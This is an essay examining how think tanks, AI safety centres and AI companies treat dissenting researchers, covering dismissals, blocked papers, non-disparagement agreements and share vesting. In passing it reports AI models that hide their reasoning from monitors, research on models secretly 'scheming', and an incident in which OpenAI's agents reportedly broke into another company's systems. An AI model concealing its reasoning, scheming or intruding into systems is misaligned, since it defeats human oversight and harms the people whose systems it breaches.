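All these cases became public because someone powerful or well connected was angry enough to talk. Slaughter had offered Lynn two months to move his programme out quietly, with a "common narrative" in which neither side would disparage the other. If he had accepted, New America would appear to have parted amicably with a successful programme. New America also puts non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, according to Cohen, who adds that few people can afford not to sign.

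Some of New America's other disputes became public only because reporters were already looking into the institute. In one, the head of a battery company telephoned Slaughter about possibly funding New America and complained about Steve LeVine, a fellow who was investigating the company. Slaughter passed the complaints on to LeVine's editor, then apologised to LeVine for interfering.

Tolerance of dissent leaves even less evidence than quiet pressure, because newspapers do not report that a director ignored a donor's angry call. Institutes are also at a disadvantage in defending themselves. AEI first responded to the Frum story by saying that it did not discuss personnel matters, so for a day or so the public heard mostly from Frum.

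The number of public quarrels is a poor measure of how tolerant an institute is. Over ten years, 40 scholars at a hypothetical institute publish something that annoys a donor, and the director forces out two of them. At a second institute, people are so frightened that only two publish such a thing, and the director forces out both. Newspapers report two disputes at each, although a critic had a 5% chance of losing her job at the first and was certain to lose it at the second. If the second institute also pays its two critics to sign non-disparagement agreements, it will look more tolerant than the first.

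Data on funding are more systematic. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, launched a public tracker of gifts from foreign governments, the US government and defence companies to 50 leading think tanks. Quincy classed more than a third of them as disclosing nothing about their donors. Other watchdogs rate think tanks on how much they disclose. New America's scores rose after the Lynn dispute, when it began to publish the amount and purpose of each donation. But people already knew that Google was a donor, and this had not protected Lynn. Transparency scores measure only whether outsiders can find out who might have influence, so an institute could get full marks and still dismiss researchers who offend donors.

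Interviews with staff come closer to measuring freedom, and at New America their results were mixed. The board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, to interview nearly 40 people connected with the institute. Most of the employees he interviewed were confident of its intellectual independence, and they did not generally think a funder had caused Lynn's departure. Others told him that people who raised concerns became known as troublemakers, or said, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them." Cohen interviewed more than three dozen current and former staff and heard more criticism, often from people who wanted anonymity because they feared retribution. Neither group was a random sample. People talking to the board's consultant had a reason to be loyal, and people who talk to a magazine about a scandal are more likely to have a grievance.

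### Rules that might have changed the outcome

A cap on each donor's share of the budget would almost certainly not have saved Lynn's job. The $21 million from Google and Schmidt's foundation averages about $1.2 million a year over New America's 18 years, while its revenue in 2016 was $38 million. Losing even that small share could still worry a director who was short of money. New America had no endowment, and going into 2017 it expected its net assets to fall by $11 million. A reserve fund might have done more than a cap to make Slaughter willing to risk losing a donor.

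A ban on donors editing research would not have helped either, since nobody accused Google of trying to do so. New America's undated *Policies and Procedures* says that donors have no influence over findings and that the institute keeps "full authority" over personnel decisions. That wording protects directors from donors, but scholars also need protection when a director is worried about how donors will react.

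| Case | Rule that might have changed the outcome | How it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lynn, New America | An outside panel must approve any dismissal within a year of work that criticised a donor | The panel might have agreed that he treated colleagues badly |
| Litan, Brookings | Managers must set the penalty for a known breach within 30 days and cannot increase it without new facts | Warren's letter might have counted as new facts |
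| Frum, AEI | A written list of duties, with a yearly review | He might have lost his salary anyway, for a documented reason |
| Koch lawsuit, Cato | No donor or founder may own the institute or appoint most of its board | A board that elects its own members can become just as uniform |
| Departures, Heritage | Staff may publicly disown a statement that did not go through the agreed procedure | People who had lost faith in the president might still have left |

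The rule for Litan's case would be the cheapest, because it needs no panel or extra money. Brookings could have reprimanded him in July, published the reprimand and sent Warren a copy in September. By July 2016 Brookings had a short *Summary of Conflict of Interest Rules for Non-Resident Scholars* (2016), which makes it harder for a scholar to miss a rule. But the summary also makes following the guidelines a condition of keeping the affiliation, so Brookings could still end an affiliation over a small breach.

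An outside panel would have had to hear from both Lynn and his colleagues, and to ask whether New America had ever dismissed anyone for giving too little notice about work that offended nobody. Slaughter would have had to produce the emails in which she mentioned Google. At the meeting after Lynn's dismissal, staff asked what would happen the next time someone's work upset a large donor. A panel would have given them a better answer, even if it had supported Slaughter.

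## Dissent in AI safety nonprofits and university centres

The best-documented dispute over dissent in AI safety's nonprofits and university centres concerns a long criticism of the field that two of its own researchers published in December 2021. Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, said that colleagues had tried to stop them. The dispute did not involve a dismissal. Both centres studied existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Of these risks, AI has attracted the most money.

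### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that the field's most influential work rested on three uncommon beliefs, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanism is the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should aim for the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the very distant future.

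Together these beliefs can justify surprising priorities. The paper cites a low estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. By that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth ten million lives, so a speculative research project could easily outrank a vaccination programme. Cremer and Kemp objected that such calculations usually assume happy future people and continued technological progress.

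Cremer and Kemp also criticised the field's standard definition of existential risk, which comes from FHI's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would qualify. They thought most people would find this odd. They accepted that an unpopular moral view might still be correct, but considered it risky for a whole field to rely on one. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best, to borrow methods from established risk assessment, and to let the public deliberate on policy.

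Cremer was therefore criticising the founder of the institute where she worked. The paper also listed the field's wealthy donors, including some who had supported the authors' centres. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given FHI more than $14 million, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre.

### Pressure before publication

In an online post that accompanied the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical. Many of the reviewers were helpful, including some who disagreed. Others accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to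 do as much good as possible with its money and careers.

Cremer said she didn't know whether those fears were justified. She did not report that any funder had threatened anyone, and the funders who replied to her post were friendly. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose ideas the paper criticised, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for more such criticism. Someone replying for Open Philanthropy was glad the paper was out and wrote that anyone who had predicted that the funder would be angry had not been speaking for it.

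If these accounts are accurate, the pressure came from people who depended on the money, not from its donors. Anne-Marie Slaughter expressed a similar worry about a donor's reaction in her emails at New America. A funder can help ease this pressure by promising in advance to support its critics. Open Philanthropy's reassurance came after publication, too late to help anyone who had already abandoned a similar paper.

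One critic of Cremer and Kemp said he had seen no evidence that they had been received as they described. Cremer's post didn't name the people who had pressed them, which protected those people but left outsiders unable to tell a threat from well-meant advice. The funders had paid for the centres where Cremer and Kemp worked, which counts against the idea that they would not tolerate critics. But they had given most of that money before the paper existed, so it doesn't show how they would treat a centre known for attacking their beliefs.

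Other objections were about the paper's quality. The same critic complained that it tried to refute total utilitarianism, longtermism and expected utility theory in about a page each, while scolding well-known philosophers for straying outside their expertise. Another commenter thought democratic control of grants would make it impossible to fund risky projects or neglected causes. A reviewer could have raised these ordinary academic objections without caring what any donor thought.

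Cremer answered that reviewers had demanded much more evidence from this paper than from work with orthodox conclusions. She noticed that the reviewers who identified most strongly with effective altruism reacted worst. They may have been biased, or they may have known the arguments under attack better than the others did and so seen more mistakes.

The opponents did not suppress the argument. A podcast, Critiques of EA (2023), featured the authors' case for reforming the movement. In September 2024 the paper became a 50-page chapter in an academic anthology (Cremer and Kemp, 2024, in *Democratising Risk*). The chapter still argued that the field relied on a moral vision that most people do not hold. There is no public sign that either author lost a post or a grant because of the paper. The lost friendships and collaborations are harder to check, but may have mattered more to two researchers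 early in their careers.

Another critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, has kept a formal connection with the Global Priorities Institute, which was FHI's neighbour in Oxford and part of the same circle. He argues that researchers overestimate existential risks, and Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad* introduces him as a senior research affiliate of the institute. But he also had a salary from elsewhere, as an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, so his case does not show that the institute would tolerate a critic on its own payroll.

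### Ten anonymous authors

In January 2023 about ten members of the effective altruism movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, an online critique of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors.

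The authors said most of them either had insecure, grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They feared for their careers, their access to the movement's events and their chances of ever getting another grant. The movement had only a few funders, and the people who ran them knew each other socially, so the authors expected a heretical remark in one application to soon reach all the other funders. They believed funders were sincere when they said they valued different opinions, but did not trust them to keep that promise.

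"Doing EA Better", a 2023 essay by anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, reported that the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, which suggests technical adjustments in the movement's own vocabulary, but resisted "deep" criticism, which attacks basic assumptions or prominent people. If that is right, a long list of published criticisms would be poor evidence of tolerance, because all of them might be shallow.

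A former researcher at one of the movement's main organisations, who had also doubted Cremer and Kemp's account, replied that the post gave almost no evidence of concrete penalties. Its two examples of people needing to hide their names were the post itself and someone else's contest entry, and he thought it circular for the authors to cite their own anonymity as proof that others must stay anonymous. He also gave examples of critics the movement had welcomed. He said Leopold Aschenbrenner was richly rewarded for challenging its views on economic growth when very young, and that some authors the former researcher had never heard of won a lot of support for using interest rates to dispute its AI forecasts.

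The authors answered that there would be few publications to point to if fear kept people from publishing. They also said that a well-known researcher with orthodox opinions was badly placed to judge how the movement treated people who were neither well known nor orthodox.

He replied that he suspected the authors wanted more diversity only where it would make the movement more left-wing, and asked which right-wing opinions they would like to see more of. They had not called for any. Any protection for dissent has to deal with this problem. If an organisation asks one group of critics to design its protections, the rules may protect only that group's opinions.

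### Why a chilling effect is hard to prove or refute

Neither side's evidence should change many minds. An outsider might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that fear suppresses deep criticism, then learn that few people have put their names to such criticism. If people are afraid, she might put the chance of seeing this at 90%. If they aren't, she might still put it at 60%, because most members of a movement agree with it and good criticism is hard to write. Her estimate that fear is at work should then rise from 50% to only 60%.

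Next she learns that the movement has rewarded some of its critics. She might think this 80% likely if there is no climate of fear and 60% likely if there is one, because shallow criticism would be safe even then. Her estimate of the probability of a climate of fear falls back to about 53%. These probabilities are invented, but the facts each side prefers to cite will largely cancel out under many similar assumptions.

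A funder could publish how often it supports applicants who have criticised it by name, compared with similar applicants who haven't, but too few named critics apply to any one AI safety funder for this to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. Suppose a funder supports 12 of 30 critics and 15 of 30 others, or 40% against 50%. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the funder would need nearly 400 people in each group.

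It could therefore take years to tell a moderately vindictive funder from a fair one. Paired test proposals avoid this problem because a funder can commission as many as it needs. Private correspondence can also reveal more than statistics, as it did at New America. An organisation could let someone independent interview staff and read the messages about an abandoned paper, then publish a summary without names.

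### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 the movement held a contest with cash prizes for criticism and "red teaming", which means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. Cash prizes can help make up for the goodwill a critic expects to lose, and a contest also shows nervous people that somebody wants to hear from them.

One entry warned that the movement had a blind spot about conflicts of interest, and that taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried carried political and ethical risks. It won no prize, and FTX collapsed later that year. According to *Doing EA Better*, the author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. A comment giving further reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried received so many downvotes that its author eventually deleted it.

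It would be unfair to condemn the judges for missing one correct warning, since other losing entries may have predicted disasters that never happened. The author's use of a pseudonym is more worrying, because the author did not feel safe signing a criticism even though the movement had asked for criticism and offered to pay for it.

A prize for criticism may mostly attract signed entries from people with little to lose. In a hypothetical case, a critic has a 5% chance of winning $20,000, but she also sees a 2% chance that signing her entry will cost her a $100,000 grant. Her expected loss is $2,000, twice her expected winnings of $1,000. Allowing pseudonyms removes much of the risk, but the author then can't use a winning entry to advance her career.

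Contest organisers also appoint the judges, and judges who share the movement's assumptions may sincerely find shallow criticism more convincing. Paying for critical research in advance, as MacAskill offered to do, means the critic does not have to work for months with no guarantee of payment, but it gives the funder even more control over who the critics are. Either way, the money covers one paper, and the critic still has to find her next job in the same field.

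### Epoch AI and the founders of Mechanize

Critics can also anger the field by worrying too little about AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced that they were leaving, or had already left, Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Besiroglu had previously apologised for Epoch's secrecy over FrontierMath. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded "You are a traitor", according to Fortune.

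It isn't clear that Epoch betrayed the AI safety movement, because it may never have belonged to it. Epoch's 2022 launch announcement described its work as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. People who want to speed up AI can use such forecasts as easily as people who want to slow it down. However, Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the effective altruism movement's forum, so some supporters assumed that it shared their fears about AI.

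The three founders had been open about their opinions. Barnett was well known for disputing the usual arguments about AI risk, and Epoch had published a long recorded debate between him and Erdil. Few organisations in the field publicise their employees' disagreements this way. One listener thought that by the end the pair were almost openly laughing at traditional safety arguments. While the founders were there, Epoch seems to have paid researchers with unorthodox views and helped them reach an audience, partly with money from donors who feared AI.

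Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, defended this arrangement. He said the staff held a range of views, which helped Epoch work out what would happen. He had helped found Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. On balance he now favoured faster development, though he still worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands. He added that several much more alarming forecasts relied heavily on Epoch's research.

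Much of the anger was about the three founders' actions rather than their beliefs. Starting a company that may speed up AI goes beyond dissent, and someone who thinks this is dangerous can condemn it and still defend the founders' right to argue for it. An organisation could make the same distinction in its rules by protecting anything employees say about AI but restricting how they use its unpublished data after they leave.

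Other critics were concerned about Epoch's funding. In February 2023 Epoch had asked donors for enough money to last until September 2025. One commenter wondered whether an organisation whose views change before it has spent its donations should offer to return the rest. One possible reply is that the donors had paid for forecasts and received them.

A refund rule would undermine the main benefit of long grants, because a researcher could bankrupt her employer by changing her mind. A fairer contract would require a refund only if the organisation stopped doing the promised work. Epoch, for example, would owe money if it stopped forecasting, but not if it forecast that AI would be safe. The same rule would protect an institute that took money from AI optimists and later concluded that AI development should stop.

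The affair also prompted calls for safety organisations to hire people who share their values. That makes less sense for forecasters than for campaigners, because agreement among forecasters is weak evidence if their employer chose them for it. One of Mechanize's founders had said that human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away. An organisation that hired only people who expected it within five years would not have hired him, and would have lost a useful opponent.

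The case doesn't show how Epoch would have responded if donors had demanded that it dismiss a sceptic. The founders left by choice, and investors were ready to back them. Someone who thinks AI research should stop would probably find it harder to attract investors, so she may depend more on keeping her job.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had support from some of the world's richest donors, but it lost its place in the university. Anders Sandberg, who worked there as a researcher, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. The institute began as a three-year project in 2005 and grew to about 40 staff. It studied subjects that many academics found ridiculous at the time, including the danger of superintelligent machines.

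A university was in some ways a good place for this work. Another part of Oxford, now called the Oxford Martin School, provided 60% of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 and encouraged research on large, long-term questions. But in the early years, staff also had to work on less relevant topics to bring in money. Unrestricted funding from Open Philanthropy later made this unnecessary. Its £13.3 million grant in 2018 came from what was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history.

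The institute never spent a large part of that grant. The faculty it belonged to had limited capacity to process new appointments and, from 2020, stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. Lead researchers and many junior staff gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The university gave little explanation for closing the institute. In a statement in the Oxford Times, it said it had made the decision after considering the best structures for academic research, as it regularly does. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Bostrom blamed "administrative headwinds" and described a "pressure to conform".

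Most of Sandberg's complaints are about procedure. For instance, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. He also admits that the institute neglected university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other departments and did not reorganise well as it grew. A faculty might reasonably tire of an institute with these problems, whatever it published.

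A faculty that disliked the institute's ideas could have used the same procedures to get rid of it, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened. An old email of Bostrom's also caused a public controversy in January 2023. The controversy can't explain the hiring freeze, which began well before it, but it did precede the decision not to renew the contracts. Outsiders can't tell whether it influenced that decision without the faculty's records.

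More donors would not have saved Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from closure, because it already had money it couldn't spend. Control over appointments mattered more than the number of donors. The institute's AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and survived as an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. A donor who wants to protect a university centre could reserve the right to move an unspent grant to another host if the university stops the centre from hiring.

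FHI sheltered ideas that outsiders thought strange, but it gave its researchers little job security, which left dissenters exposed. It usually hired them on contracts of two or three years, because dismissing people at Oxford was almost impossible, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of them. He thinks short contracts allowed the institute to take chances on unusual people. They probably did, and some posts may always have been meant to be temporary. But a junior researcher who disagreed with the director would have known that most of her colleagues would not be kept on.

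### The field's own forums and funders

Since then, AI safety has come to depend less on universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers built a separate system, with its own training programmes, donors and places to publish. The AI Alignment Forum, for instance, is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Even people who work on AI safety professionally must earn the trust of existing members before they can join, usually by posting good work on LessWrong.

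In AI safety, funding and friendship connect the same people. METR has hired from AI companies and from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. In the San Francisco area, researchers often live with, date and work alongside people from organisations they fund, judge or compete with. A researcher who offends a colleague may therefore also offend a flatmate or a future grantmaker.

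According to Transformer, such a group may mistake agreement for truth. One possible example is the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods.

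Some researchers have also criticised work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared it with the studies of ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. They pointed out that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that this group already believed very powerful AI was near. The critics took the risk seriously but wanted better evidence for it.

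There is also a good case for the arrangement. Even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. A forum post can get detailed comments within days, and anyone can read it for free. Hiring people they already know also saves time, which matters to those who think AI could destroy humanity within a decade.

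The separate system also protected a view that was once unpopular. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed concerns about controlling AI as "very fringe" until recently. If early researchers had needed approval from ordinary computer science departments, many would probably have switched to other topics. As in Zollman's simulations, a poorly connected group kept testing an idea that the majority had dropped.

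But the isolation that protected those researchers from a hostile majority can now keep criticism from reaching the views most of them share. Krueger once listed reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. Some said they were too busy or did not know how to write such papers, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Someone who feels that way will seldom meet heterodox researchers, and so will have no need to penalise them.

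The field could get more outside criticism without slowing down. Each year, a funder could choose 100 influential posts or papers after publication and pay two experts from other fields to review each one publicly, at $2,000 per review. This would cost $400,000, or 0.04% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. Some reviewers would misunderstand the work, and the researchers could point this out below the reviews.

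Coefficient Giving already pays for some criticism of its own circle. It is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article on insularity. The article is fairly mild and names Coefficient Giving without criticising any of its grants. A better test of Coefficient Giving's tolerance for criticism would be whether it renewed Transformer's funding after an article arguing that one of Coefficient Giving's largest grants had been a mistake.

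## Dissent inside AI companies

An AI company can penalise a researcher in more ways than a university or nonprofit can. It can block her paper, dismiss her without giving a reason, or hold back shares worth many times her salary. It also has secrets that competitors and foreign governments want, so it has better reasons than most employers to control what its staff say.

### Blocked papers and unwelcome subjects

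In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warned that these models pick up prejudices in the text they learn from and use a lot of energy. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

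Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, and it ended her employment immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

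Dean's complaints may have been accurate, but Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn rather than corrected, even though an author can usually add missing references in an afternoon. An academic conference published the paper in March 2021, so it met ordinary scholarly standards, although a company may set higher ones for work that carries its name. About 7,000 people signed a letter protesting at Gebru's treatment, and AIWI says the case helped bring about Google's responsible AI unit.

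Mitchell then searched her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her a month later, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. An employee who suspects retaliation needs documents to prove it, but collecting them can breach security rules. A company could avoid this problem by naming an outside lawyer to whom staff may always send such documents.

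Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. AIWI says OpenAI suppressed research on AI's harm to the economy, but it relied on published accounts from insiders and did not contact the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI, unlike a research institute, puts the technology into the world and so has to offer solutions as well as describe problems.

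A company that sincerely held Kwon's position could still publish little bad news, because job losses are much easier to measure than to solve. No rejected paper appears to have become public, so outsiders can't check whether the work was weak, unfinished or merely unwelcome. Gebru's paper was hard to suppress because she had co-authors outside Google. When every author works for the company, a manager can stop a paper without anyone outside knowing it existed.

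### Dismissals with disputed causes

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. The year before, he had warned colleagues that the Chinese authorities might obtain the company's technology, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). He says he also raised his security concerns with the board, and that this was the real reason for his dismissal. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

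Both sides agree that he shared a document but dispute whether it contained anything secret and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for sharing it.

Later events have made his warnings look more reasonable. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. But the arrest does not show why OpenAI dismissed the man who gave the earlier warnings, because he could have been right about security and still have broken a confidentiality rule.

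In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues see a pattern in the timing, because the dismissal came weeks after her objections, but they acknowledge that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

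The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation for a safety executive than for most employees, because raising objections is part of her job. If she objects to something every two months, any dismissal by OpenAI will come within two months of an objection, whatever the reason. The date of the discrimination complaint would be more informative. If the colleague complained before the executive opposed the product, her opposition can't have prompted the complaint, though it could still have influenced the penalty.

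The colleague deserves a fair hearing too. A rule against dismissing anyone within a year of opposing a launch would have protected the dissenter whether or not the complaint was true. Instead, someone outside her chain of command could have compared the evidence and the penalty with those in earlier discrimination cases, then reported privately to both of them to avoid publicly identifying witnesses.

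OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 after an inquiry into a leak. A month earlier The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, security staff questioned several employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three former employees deny ever giving confidential information to an outsider.

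The leak concerned the same subject as their dissent. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning, which is one of the few ways to notice that it is planning something harmful. In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. He said he had permission to discuss this with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets first. When details of a secret design leak, people who have argued against it are obvious suspects. Even an honest investigator might question them first, and their colleagues might conclude that arguing is dangerous.

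OpenAI told NPR, in a report republished by KJZZ, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluation group. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she reported it immediately.

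OpenAI questioned other employees too, so it has the comparison an outsider would need. It could let an independent lawyer check whether people who used Signal or opened the wrong email, but had never campaigned about model design, kept their jobs. It has little incentive to. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and the blogger thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. A vague accusation is harder to refute in public, so a company worried about its reputation may prefer to be vague even when it has a good case.

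In a letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The agreements make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the three to escape outside scrutiny, though they don't show whether it wanted to be rid of the three themselves.

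Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit by an engineer who says Elon Musk's xAI dismissed him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot Grok. These are only his allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages it would not otherwise release.

AIWI has collected six cases of named people who raised concerns at AI and large technology companies. One still works for the same company, and three have founded organisations. Another won two legal cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed. AIWI chose the six from more than 70 cases, so they aren't evidence of how often speaking up ends a career. The collection also includes only people who thought their employers were too careless, and would leave out, for example, an employee who lost a promotion for saying that the company exaggerated the danger.

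### Promises not to criticise

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares that had already vested, which most people would regard as pay they had earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders didn't know why former employees said so little.

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI after leaving the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares, which made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. After press reports that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause allowing the company to take back vested shares. He said OpenAI had never used it, and the company promised not to do so in future. OpenAI also released former employees from their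 promises not to criticise it, except where it had agreed not to criticise them in return.

Altman may well have been right that OpenAI had never used the clause, but it could silence former employees without being used. A former employee who expects to lose $2 million in shares if she speaks will keep quiet, and the company then has no reason to take them. Even if she sees only a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel her shares, speaking has an expected cost of $100,000, and many people would not pay that to publish a critical blog post.

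AIWI cites a LessWrong post according to which the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. With so few public confirmations, outsiders can't check how completely OpenAI carried out its promise. OpenAI may have released the others too, since people with nothing critical to say have no reason to announce their release.

In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators wrote that public trust depended partly on OpenAI's employment practices, along with its safety testing and cybersecurity. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements in 2024 and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

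Other contracts can have a similar effect. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticising the company. Facebook staff denounced the book, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, then used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer reports that, on stage in London, she pretended to seal her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. A company that gives up non-disparagement agreements should therefore check what other agreements its former employees have signed.

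### How vesting sets the price of leaving

Vesting means that an employee earns her shares over time. When she joins, the company promises her a number of shares, but she owns none of them at first. If she stays until a date called the cliff, she receives the shares for all the months she has worked so far. After that she receives more every month or quarter until she has the full amount, often after four years. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally keeps the shares that have vested and loses the rest.

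In an invented example, a company promises a researcher $2.4 million in shares over four years, or $50,000 a month, with a cliff at six months. The table is based on a constant share price.

| She leaves after | Shares she keeps | Shares she gives up | What two more months would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $2.4 million | $300,000 |
| 6 months | $300,000 | $2.1 million | $100,000 |
| 24 months | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $100,000 |
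| 46 months | $2.3 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 48 months | $2.4 million | $0 | $0 |

A researcher who develops doubts in her fourth month has an unusually strong reason to say nothing for the eight weeks until her first shares vest. If the share price has risen fivefold since she joined, at 24 months she would own $6 million in shares and would lose another $6 million by leaving. Companies often promise further shares each year, each batch with its own four-year schedule, so she may never reach a date when leaving costs her nothing. The company can also choose when to dismiss her, and at the original share price it saves $300,000 by doing so the day before her first shares vest.

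Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him complicit in a race.

Such a sacrifice is fairly good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right. He could also afford it better than a new employee without savings, because he had spent about three years at OpenAI and kept his shares there. Those shares gave him a financial interest in Anthropic's main rival, though he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In November 2026 he called the shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked money. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give their full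 value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

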